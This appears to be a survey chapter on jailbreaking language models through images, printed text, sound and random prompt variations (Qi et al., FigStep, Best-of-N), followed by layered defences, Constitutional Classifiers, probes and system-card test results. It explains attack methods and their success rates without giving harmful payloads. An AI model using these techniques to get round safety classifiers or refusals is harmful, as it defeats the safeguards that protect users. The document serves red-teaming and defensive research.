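### Why pixels are easier to adjust than tokens

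Models that accept pictures can receive a harmful request, or a disguised attack, without any text going through the tokenizer. In a common design, a vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers that enter the language model alongside the token embeddings. These lists don't have to match the embedding of any token in the vocabulary. By changing the picture, attackers can therefore adjust the model's embeddings almost directly, which they couldn't do with text.

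Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, searched for a picture *x* that made 66 hateful sentences *y*₁ … *y*₆₆ as likely as possible:

*L*(*x*) = −Σ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*)

This is much like the quantity that GCG minimises, with a picture in place of the suffix. The program calculates the gradient for every pixel, changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers *L*, and repeats. Unlike a swap of tokens, each step can be small enough for the gradient to remain a good guide. If the picture has to keep looking like the original *x*₀, the program also limits the change in each colour value:

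|*x* − *x*₀| ≤ *ε*

At *ε* = 16/255, no value can move by more than about 6% of its range.

Pictures also offer far more combinations than text. In MiniGPT-4, an open model built on Vicuna, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels takes up the space of 32 tokens. There are about 10^362,507 possible pictures of that size, but only 10^128 sequences of 32 words from a 10,000-word dictionary. With a reliable gradient, the larger space gives the program more ways to reach a low value of *L*, though it would make blind guessing harder.

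The researchers paired the finished pictures with 40 harmful instructions and read MiniGPT-4's answers themselves. They also searched for 32 tokens of text with the same goal, which took about 12 times as much computing. The table shows success rates for the four kinds of instruction.

| Input alongside the instruction | Attacks on social groups | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
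|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| Picture changed by at most 16/255 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Picture changed without limit | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |
| Text found by search | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% |

MiniGPT-4 was not very safe to begin with, but one picture made it more likely to help with harmful requests in every category, including crimes that the 66 sentences never mentioned. The text search even made the model less likely to help with violence. Qi and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove pictures are inherently easier to attack with, because better methods of searching over text might narrow the gap.

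Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, found a larger gap between image and text attacks. Their pictures made all four open models they tested produce a chosen toxic phrase in every case, while the best text search succeeded at most 8% of the time on Vicuna. To check whether Vicuna was really that robust, they tested the search methods on GPT-2, using puzzles known to have a solution. The better method solved only 11% of them, and 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. They concluded that the search methods were too weak to show that a text model was safe, and conjectured that a better one would break such models, which GCG soon did.

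Attack pictures can also lose much of their effect on models they weren't made for. When Qi and colleagues tried a picture made for MiniGPT-4 on InstructBLIP, another model built on Vicuna, the share of toxic answers on a standard test rose from 34.2% to 57.5%. On a model built on Llama 2, the share rose from 9.2% to only 17.9%, compared with 52.3% for a picture made for that model. The exact pixels matter too. Adding noise to the unrestricted picture and having an image generator clean it up reduced toxic answers on MiniGPT-4 from 66.0% to 31–34%, about the level for an ordinary picture.

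Later attacks reduced some of these limits. *Jailbreak in pieces* (2023) needed access only to the vision encoder, not to the language model behind it. *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* (Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues, 2025) fitted one picture to several models at once to make them begin their replies with an agreeable phrase, which is also GCG's aim. The attack succeeded on up to 93% of requests with some models, and pictures fitted to several models also worked on models outside that group.

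### A request printed in a picture

An image attack doesn't need any of this calculation. In *FigStep*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) rewrote each question as the title of an unfinished list, so that "How do I bake bread?" would become "Steps to bake bread". They printed the title in a plain image and added a neutral text message asking the model to complete the list. Across six open models, the attack succeeded for an average of 82.5% of harmful requests.

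Gong and colleagues think the cause is how developers build these models. Developers often connect a vision encoder to a language model that has already had safety training. Further training teaches the combined model that a picture of a word means the same as the word, but doesn't teach it to refuse harmful requests shown in pictures. This is another case of mismatched generalisation, and the text tokenizer can't be the cause because the request never passes through it. The list format probably helps too, so the picture may not account for the full 82.5%.

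FigStep resembles ArtPrompt, which drew sensitive words as ASCII art, but models read pictures of text much better. Filters can read these pictures too, so the researchers developed versions of the attack to evade text-recognition software. They later made another version for GPT-4V and GPT-4o that applies payload splitting to images, cutting the picture into pieces that are each harmless on their own.

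### Best-of-N: the same attack on text, images and sound

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) applies one method to text, images and sound. A program randomly changes a request, sends it to the model, and repeats until the model gives a harmful answer or the program reaches *N* attempts. For text, it shuffles letters, changes capitals and adds small errors, so "banana bread" might become "bAnnaa BReqd". For images, it prints the request in random fonts, colours and positions. For sound, it changes the speed, pitch and volume of a recording and adds noise or music. The method needs neither the model's gradients nor its probabilities.

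The researchers used 159 HarmBench requests and checked by hand every answer their classifier flagged. They counted an answer as a success even if it gave only part of the information. The table shows success rates for 10,000 attempts with text and 7,200 with images or sound.

| Model | Text | Images | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 56% | 71% (voice version) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 33% | – |
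| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 25% | 59% |

A single plain request succeeded 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Many attacks succeeded in far fewer than 10,000 attempts. With 100 attempts, the success rate was 41% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% on GPT-4o, and the GPT-4o run cost $9.

For text, 500 altered copies of a prompt succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as 500 identical ones, depending on the model, so repetition alone doesn't explain these results. The program hadn't found reliable trigger strings either, since successful prompts worked again only 30% of the time for text, 25% for images and 15% for sound. The researchers found no clear pattern in which changes worked, and conclude that the changes mainly add variety to the model's answers, some of which happen to be harmful.

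For most models, the success rate after *N* attempts roughly follows a power law:

−log(success rate) = *a* · *N*^(−*b*)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's two results, 41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000, correspond to *a* ≈ 3.2 and *b* ≈ 0.28. With those values, the formula gives about 62% at 1,000 attempts and 88% at 100,000. Hughes and colleagues used such curves to predict later results from the first 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points.

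The formula looks like the one for many-shot jailbreaking, but here *N* is the number of separate prompts, and the model learns nothing between them. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, point out that a power law is puzzling here because the chance that every attempt at any one request fails shrinks exponentially, which is much faster.

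Requests differ greatly in difficulty. For example, a test might have three requests with success probabilities of 10%, 1% and 0.1% per attempt.

| Attempts | Easy request | Medium request | Hard request | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 25% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 88% |

Each request goes from nearly certain to fail to nearly certain to succeed fairly quickly, but different requests do so at different times, so the average success rate climbs slowly. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average follows a power law with exponent *b* when the share of requests with a very small success probability *p* is proportional to *p*^(*b*−1). Llama 3 8B was an exception, but it fits this explanation. Every request eventually succeeded on it, so no group of very hard requests slowed the average, and its success rate rose faster than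 a power law.

Best-of-N also gives some evidence on whether the tokenizer matters. Shuffled letters and random capitals break words into unusual tokens, and work on adversarial tokenisation suggests that such tokens can weaken refusals on their own. With 7,200 attempts on GPT-4o, text succeeded on 87% of requests and images on 56%, so unusual tokens may have helped. But the attack also works well when the request is in a picture or a recording, which has no text tokens to break up. Requests that were hard to get answered on one model also tended to be hard on others, which would be less likely if success depended mainly on how each tokenizer split the words.

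Hughes and colleagues' sound results seem to hold for other models too. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) compared attacks on ten open models and found that random acoustic changes exposed serious weaknesses, while placing a spoken request inside a story was quicker. The defences it tested made the models less useful for harmless requests. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports that even changing a speaker's accent or emotion can make an attack much more successful.

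Combining methods reduced the number of attempts an attack needed. Many-shot jailbreaking with 100 examples succeeded on 6.3% of the requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Hughes and colleagues put those examples in front of their randomly altered requests, they reached a 74% success rate with 274 attempts instead of about 6,000.

### Did these attacks replace the older ones?

Attacks through the tokenizer, meaning, images and sound overlapped in time rather than following one another in that order. Soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, users were wording requests to get around its refusals. Carlini and colleagues describe early attacks in which the user posed as a researcher who needed examples of what a language model should not say. Qi and colleagues published their image attack shortly before GCG appeared, and PAIR followed within months. New tokenizer attacks were still appearing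 in 2025, including adversarial tokenisation, jailbreaks with typed control tokens and invisible suffixes made of variation selectors.

The attacks that were practical against commercial chatbots changed. GCG suffixes had transferred to GPT-4 in mid-2023, but they no longer worked on it in tests that Zeng and colleagues published in January 2024, while persuasive prompts did work. An outsider who can send only text will usually have more success with sentences or random variations than with a string optimized against another model.

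The strongest link between the old and new attacks is that models can understand more kinds of input than their safety training covers. This applied to Base64 and languages with little training data, and it seems to apply to printed pictures and probably to verse. It explains persuasion and Crescendo less well, because polite English conversation is a familiar form of input. Wei and colleagues' other explanation, that training to be helpful competes with training to refuse, fits those attacks better.

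Attacks through meaning, images and sound mostly don't depend on one model's vocabulary. A glitch token can be harmless on a model with a different tokenizer, but a persuasive argument or a request printed in an image doesn't need any particular vocabulary entry. Images optimized with gradients are the main exception to this move away from model-specific attacks, since they often work best on the model or vision encoder the attacker made them for.

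## Defences in layers and how current models fare

Developers at first repaired most of these faults one at a time, but a patch for one technique does little against the next. OpenAI blocked prompts that repeated a single token, and attackers switched to pairs of tokens. Base64 requests stopped working on GPT-4 within months, and attackers tried other encodings. Developers still patch single techniques when they need a quick fix. After a jailbreak technique prompted US export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company brought Fable 5 back with a new classifier. The classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

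Companies combine several defences, hoping that one will stop what another misses. OpenAI's *path to astra* lists refusals learned in training, classifiers around the model, and later analysis that detects and disrupts misuse. Applications can also clean the text before the model receives it and limit what an agent may do.

| Layer | Works best against | Works poorly against |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning and re-encoding the input | Typed control tokens, invisible characters, unusual tokenisations, known glitch tokens | Persuasion, verse, requests spread over a conversation |
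| Safety training | Kinds of attack that the training covered | New encodings, very long prompts |
| Classifiers on inputs and outputs | Suffixes, many-shot prompts, harmful answers in plain language | Answers in code, harmful tasks cut into harmless-looking parts |
| Watching accounts | Best-of-N and other attacks that need many attempts | An attack that works first time, attackers with many accounts |
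| Limits on an agent's actions | Damage from prompt injection | Harmful text in an answer |

Output classifiers are especially useful against tokenizer attacks. A GCG suffix, a glitch token or an unusual tokenisation disguises only the request. The harmful answer normally comes out as readable text, so a classifier can catch it without recognising the attack. An attacker can evade the classifier by asking for an encoded answer as well, as Wei and colleagues did with Base64. None of the outer layers protects an open-weight model that the attacker runs on their own hardware.

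A second layer of defence helps only if it catches attacks that the first misses. Suppose two classifiers each miss 5% of attacks. If their errors are unrelated, 0.25% of attacks get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, 5% do. A second layer can also add false alarms. Two filters that each block 0.1% of harmless requests could together block up to 0.2%.

### Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented system of this kind is Anthropic's. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two classifiers, one for the user's input and one for the model's output, which the company trained to stop "universal" jailbreaks. These are single methods that work on nearly any forbidden question, so one could help someone through all the steps of a dangerous project. The tests concentrated on chemical weapons and similar dangers, and the system was not meant to block minor problems such as swearing.

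The "constitution" here is a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Anthropic used a language model to write many requests and answers of both kinds, then translated, encoded and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks. It trained the classifiers on the results and a large pool of harmless text. The disguised versions directly address mismatched generalisation. When a new danger appears, the company can edit the list and generate new training data.

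After each token the model writes, the output classifier estimates whether the full answer will be harmful, and it can stop the answer partway through. According to *Constitutional Classifiers*, this blocks many common universal jailbreaks, including many-shot prompts and GCG suffixes. The input classifier is also meant to catch attempts to get around the output classifier, such as a request for an answer in cipher.

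Anthropic first tested a prototype by offering outsiders up to $15,000 to find one method that would get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none succeeded. But the prototype also refused far too many harmless requests and was expensive to run, so the result didn't show that a usable system would withstand attack.

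The company then built a more practical version and tested it on 10,000 jailbreak prompts written by a language model. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. The new version refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. The 4.4% comes from a fixed set of prompts, so it measures resistance to attackers who don't adjust to the classifiers.

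In a public challenge in February 2025, four of 339 participants got past all eight questions, and one of the four had found a universal jailbreak. Successful methods included role-play, replacing suspicious words with innocent ones, and using ciphers and other encodings to hide the answer from the output classifier. Training on encoded text had evidently not covered every encoding.

### The 2026 version

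*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) addresses two weaknesses of the earlier design. Attackers could use payload splitting, for example by scattering a forbidden request through the functions of a long program. They could also have the model use code words, so that its answer looked harmless to a classifier that checked it without the question. The new system evaluates each answer together with the conversation that led to it.

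Reading everything twice is expensive, so a cheap classifier checks all the traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. To take invented numbers, if the cheap check costs 1% of what the chatbot costs to run, the thorough one costs 25%, and 4% of exchanges go on to the thorough check, the total is

1% + 0.04 · 25% = 2%

Part of the saving comes from linear probes. A probe takes numbers the chatbot has already computed internally, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds them up to get a harmfulness score. This takes almost no extra computation. The researchers average the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token can't easily set off an alarm. They trained the probe on about a quarter of their data, and more examples didn't improve it.

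In tests on Claude Sonnet 4, the best probe was nearly as robust as separate classifiers built from small Claude models. Combining a probe with a separate classifier worked better still, because their errors were more independent than those of two separate classifiers. The researchers set every system in this comparison to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats, so that none could appear more robust just by refusing more.

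A probe may be well suited to attacks that use a disguise the model understands but a filter doesn't. It has no separate tokenizer to mislead, and if the model has decoded a cipher, the activations the probe uses should contain some trace of the meaning. This is roughly the "safety-capability parity" that Wei and colleagues called for in 2023. A probe could still fail, because it has to learn what harmful content looks like inside the model, and an unfamiliar encoding could look different there too.

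The finished system refused 0.05% of production traffic and used about a fortieth of the compute of a single large classifier that checks every exchange. In 1,700 hours of red-teaming (people trying to break the system), no attack got answers to all eight test questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. Attackers who adapt to a published defence have usually broken it, as *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found for most of the 12 defences it tested. The red-teaming result is therefore stronger evidence than a low attack success rate on old prompts.

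Covering more subjects brings more false alarms. When Fable 5 came out, its safeguards sent queries on some topics, including cybersecurity, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions and sometimes caught harmless requests. That figure counts whole sessions and includes real misuse, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.05%, but the false alarms are a noticeable burden for people doing legitimate security work. Anthropic also relies heavily on this outer layer. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable because it has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

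### Would models that read bytes end tokenizer attacks?

Replacing the tokenizer would remove some of these attacks at the source. The obstacle has been cost, because a text contains several times as many bytes as tokens. *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) reduces the cost by grouping bytes into "patches" of varying length. A small language model first estimates how hard each next byte is to predict, measured by the entropy

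*H* = −Σ *p*(*b*) · log₂ *p*(*b*)

where *p*(*b*) is the probability of byte *b* and the sum covers all 256 values. If four bytes are equally likely and the rest impossible, *H* is 2 bits. If one byte is nearly certain, *H* is close to zero. A new patch starts wherever *H* rises above a threshold, which often happens at the start of a word. A small encoder then turns each patch into a list of numbers, the large model processes these lists, and a small decoder turns the results back into bytes. The large model does its expensive work once per patch, so predictable text costs less. A later design, H-Net, has no separate model for this and learns where to divide the text along with everything else.

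The researchers compared their byte model with a model of the same size that used Llama 3's tokenizer and had trained on the same amount of text. Both had to pick the most plausible ending for a short passage. On normal text, the byte model scored 80.6% and the tokenizer model 79.1%. When the researchers dropped letters, repeated them or changed their capitalization, the scores fell to about 64% and 57%. On a spelling test, the byte model scored 99.9% and the tokenizer model 1.1%.

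This comes closer to isolating the tokenizer than any comparison between chatbots. But Llama 3.1, which uses the tokenizer and was trained on about 16 times as much text, also scored about 64% on the altered passages. More training data can apparently give a model with a tokenizer much of the same tolerance for noise, but not the same ability to spell. The tests also measured understanding, not refusals, and neither of the two matched models had safety training.

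If models read bytes instead of tokens, adversarial tokenisation and most glitch tokens would disappear. A model would learn nothing about the 13 of 256 byte values that never occur in valid UTF-8, the usual encoding for text, but a user who can send only valid text can't produce them. The Byte Latent Transformer might still have some risk from its extra embeddings for groups of three to eight bytes, because some groups are very rare.

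Other attacks would still work without a tokenizer. Lookalike and invisible characters would still get through and could also move the boundaries between patches. Chat templates would still need markers, which users could imitate. GCG could search over bytes instead of tokens, with fewer choices at each position but more positions to fill. Many-shot prompts, persuasion and requests in pictures don't depend on tokenization. Ciphers might even become more effective, because a model that can spell is probably better at decoding them.

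### Prompt injection and jailbreak tests on Claude Opus 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which reports the model's safety tests, describes a jailbreak test in which a helpful-only model tries to get Opus 5 to help with cyberattacks. The attacking model can call Opus 5 up to 400 times, learns when the safeguards have blocked it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. An attempt counts as a success only if a program confirms that the cyberattack worked in an isolated test environment. Anthropic describes the success rate as very low and similar to Fable 5's.

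The company also found no "critical severity" jailbreak, meaning one that is easy to find and use, works on many tasks, and adds a lot to what the attacker could already do. A jailbreak that doesn't meet all these criteria could still do harm. Anthropic later reported the same finding for Fable 5.1.

The prompt injection results are more detailed. The table gives success rates with the models' extended reasoning on. The safeguards are probes that check tool results for injected instructions. The browser test also uses a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

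| Task | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, safeguards | Scenarios broken on Opus 5, without and with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.03% | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 and 4 of 40 |
| Using a computer | 7.14% | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 and 1 of 14 |
| Browsing | 31.5% | 3.70% | 0% | 11 and 0 of 129 |

The attacker had 200 attempts at each coding and computer scenario and 10 at each browsing scenario. Only about one coding attempt in 180 succeeded without safeguards, but with so many attempts, at least one succeeded in a third of the scenarios. The attacking program had practised on the same coding scenarios with earlier models, so the coding result partly measures how well its attacks transfer to a new model. An attacker that had practised on Opus 5 might do better. But real attackers rarely know the exact task in advance or get 200 attempts unnoticed.

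Zero failures in 129 browsing scenarios is impressive, but the true failure rate could still be about 2%. A stronger model also isn't necessarily safer. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 failed on 29.7% of browsing attempts, while the less capable Sonnet 5 failed on 0.93%. In coding, Mythos 5 failed on only 0.45%, so results for one kind of task may not carry over to another.

### GPT-6 Astra and its successors

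OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of the model's own refusals with its production classifiers switched off. One test used a fixed set of prompts that attacking models had written to break earlier GPT models. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, which helps show whether the training carries over to unfamiliar attackers. In a second test, the attacker adjusted its approach over several messages, and Astra passed only if it withstood every attempt the attacker was allowed. Astra did better than earlier models on both tests.

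OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Part of a gap like this can come from the choice of prompts. If a developer collects attacks because they beat its older models, those models will look worse than they are in normal use. OpenAI warns of this in its fixed set of prompts.

Astra also withstood 99.79% of indirect prompt injections in an internal test, up from 96.23%. Most people use smaller models, which did slightly worse. *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report by 鲍, gives 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol, which paying ChatGPT users get, and 95.80% for GPT-6 Luna, the free version.

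OpenAI and Anthropic both used a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, made up of injections that people devised in a competition. The figures below are the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

| Model | Anthropic's test, 1,130 attacks | OpenAI's test, 1,810 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |

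GPT-5.6 Sol scored worse in OpenAI's version of the test than in Anthropic's, so OpenAI's was probably harder, and Opus 5's 2.0% can't be compared directly with Astra's 8.5%. Opus 5 still seems to be ahead, since its result was a tenth of Sol's and Astra's was about a third. Anthropic also tested Opus 5 without extra safeguards, while OpenAI left Astra's on.

In Anthropic's test, a single attempt on Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and at least one of fifteen attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. If the attempts were independent, the second figure would be 38%, so the weakness is probably concentrated in certain scenarios.

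A new model version may not resist attacks better than the last. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance worsen while developing these models and adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests, but this only partly solved the problem.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a case in which one layer of defence made up for the failure of another. SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, gave the model tasks that involved evading the safety screening of DNA orders. With OpenAI's biology classifiers switched off, an early variant refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. Variants with the full safeguards still refused every request because the classifiers blocked them, so an ordinary user would not have noticed the problem. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied a variant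 that refused every request even without the classifiers. SecureBio argues that the model's own refusals still matter because a jailbreak can get past classifiers, and because companies switch them off for some trusted customers.

### Encodings, special tokens and many-shot prompts in the tests

Anthropic and OpenAI group these jailbreak and injection results by kind of harm, product or number of attempts, not by technique, so there are no separate figures for encoded requests, forged control tokens or many-shot prompts. An automated attacker may well try a cipher or a fake user turn without being told to, and any success would count towards the overall rate. But a low overall rate could mean either that the model resisted such attacks or that the attacker hardly used them.

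An attacking model that sends plain text through the normal interface tests how the software handles typed special-token markers only if it happens to type them. A good score on someone else's platform is also no evidence that developers who run an open model on their own server are encoding user text safely. They would need to send the markers themselves and check which token numbers come out.
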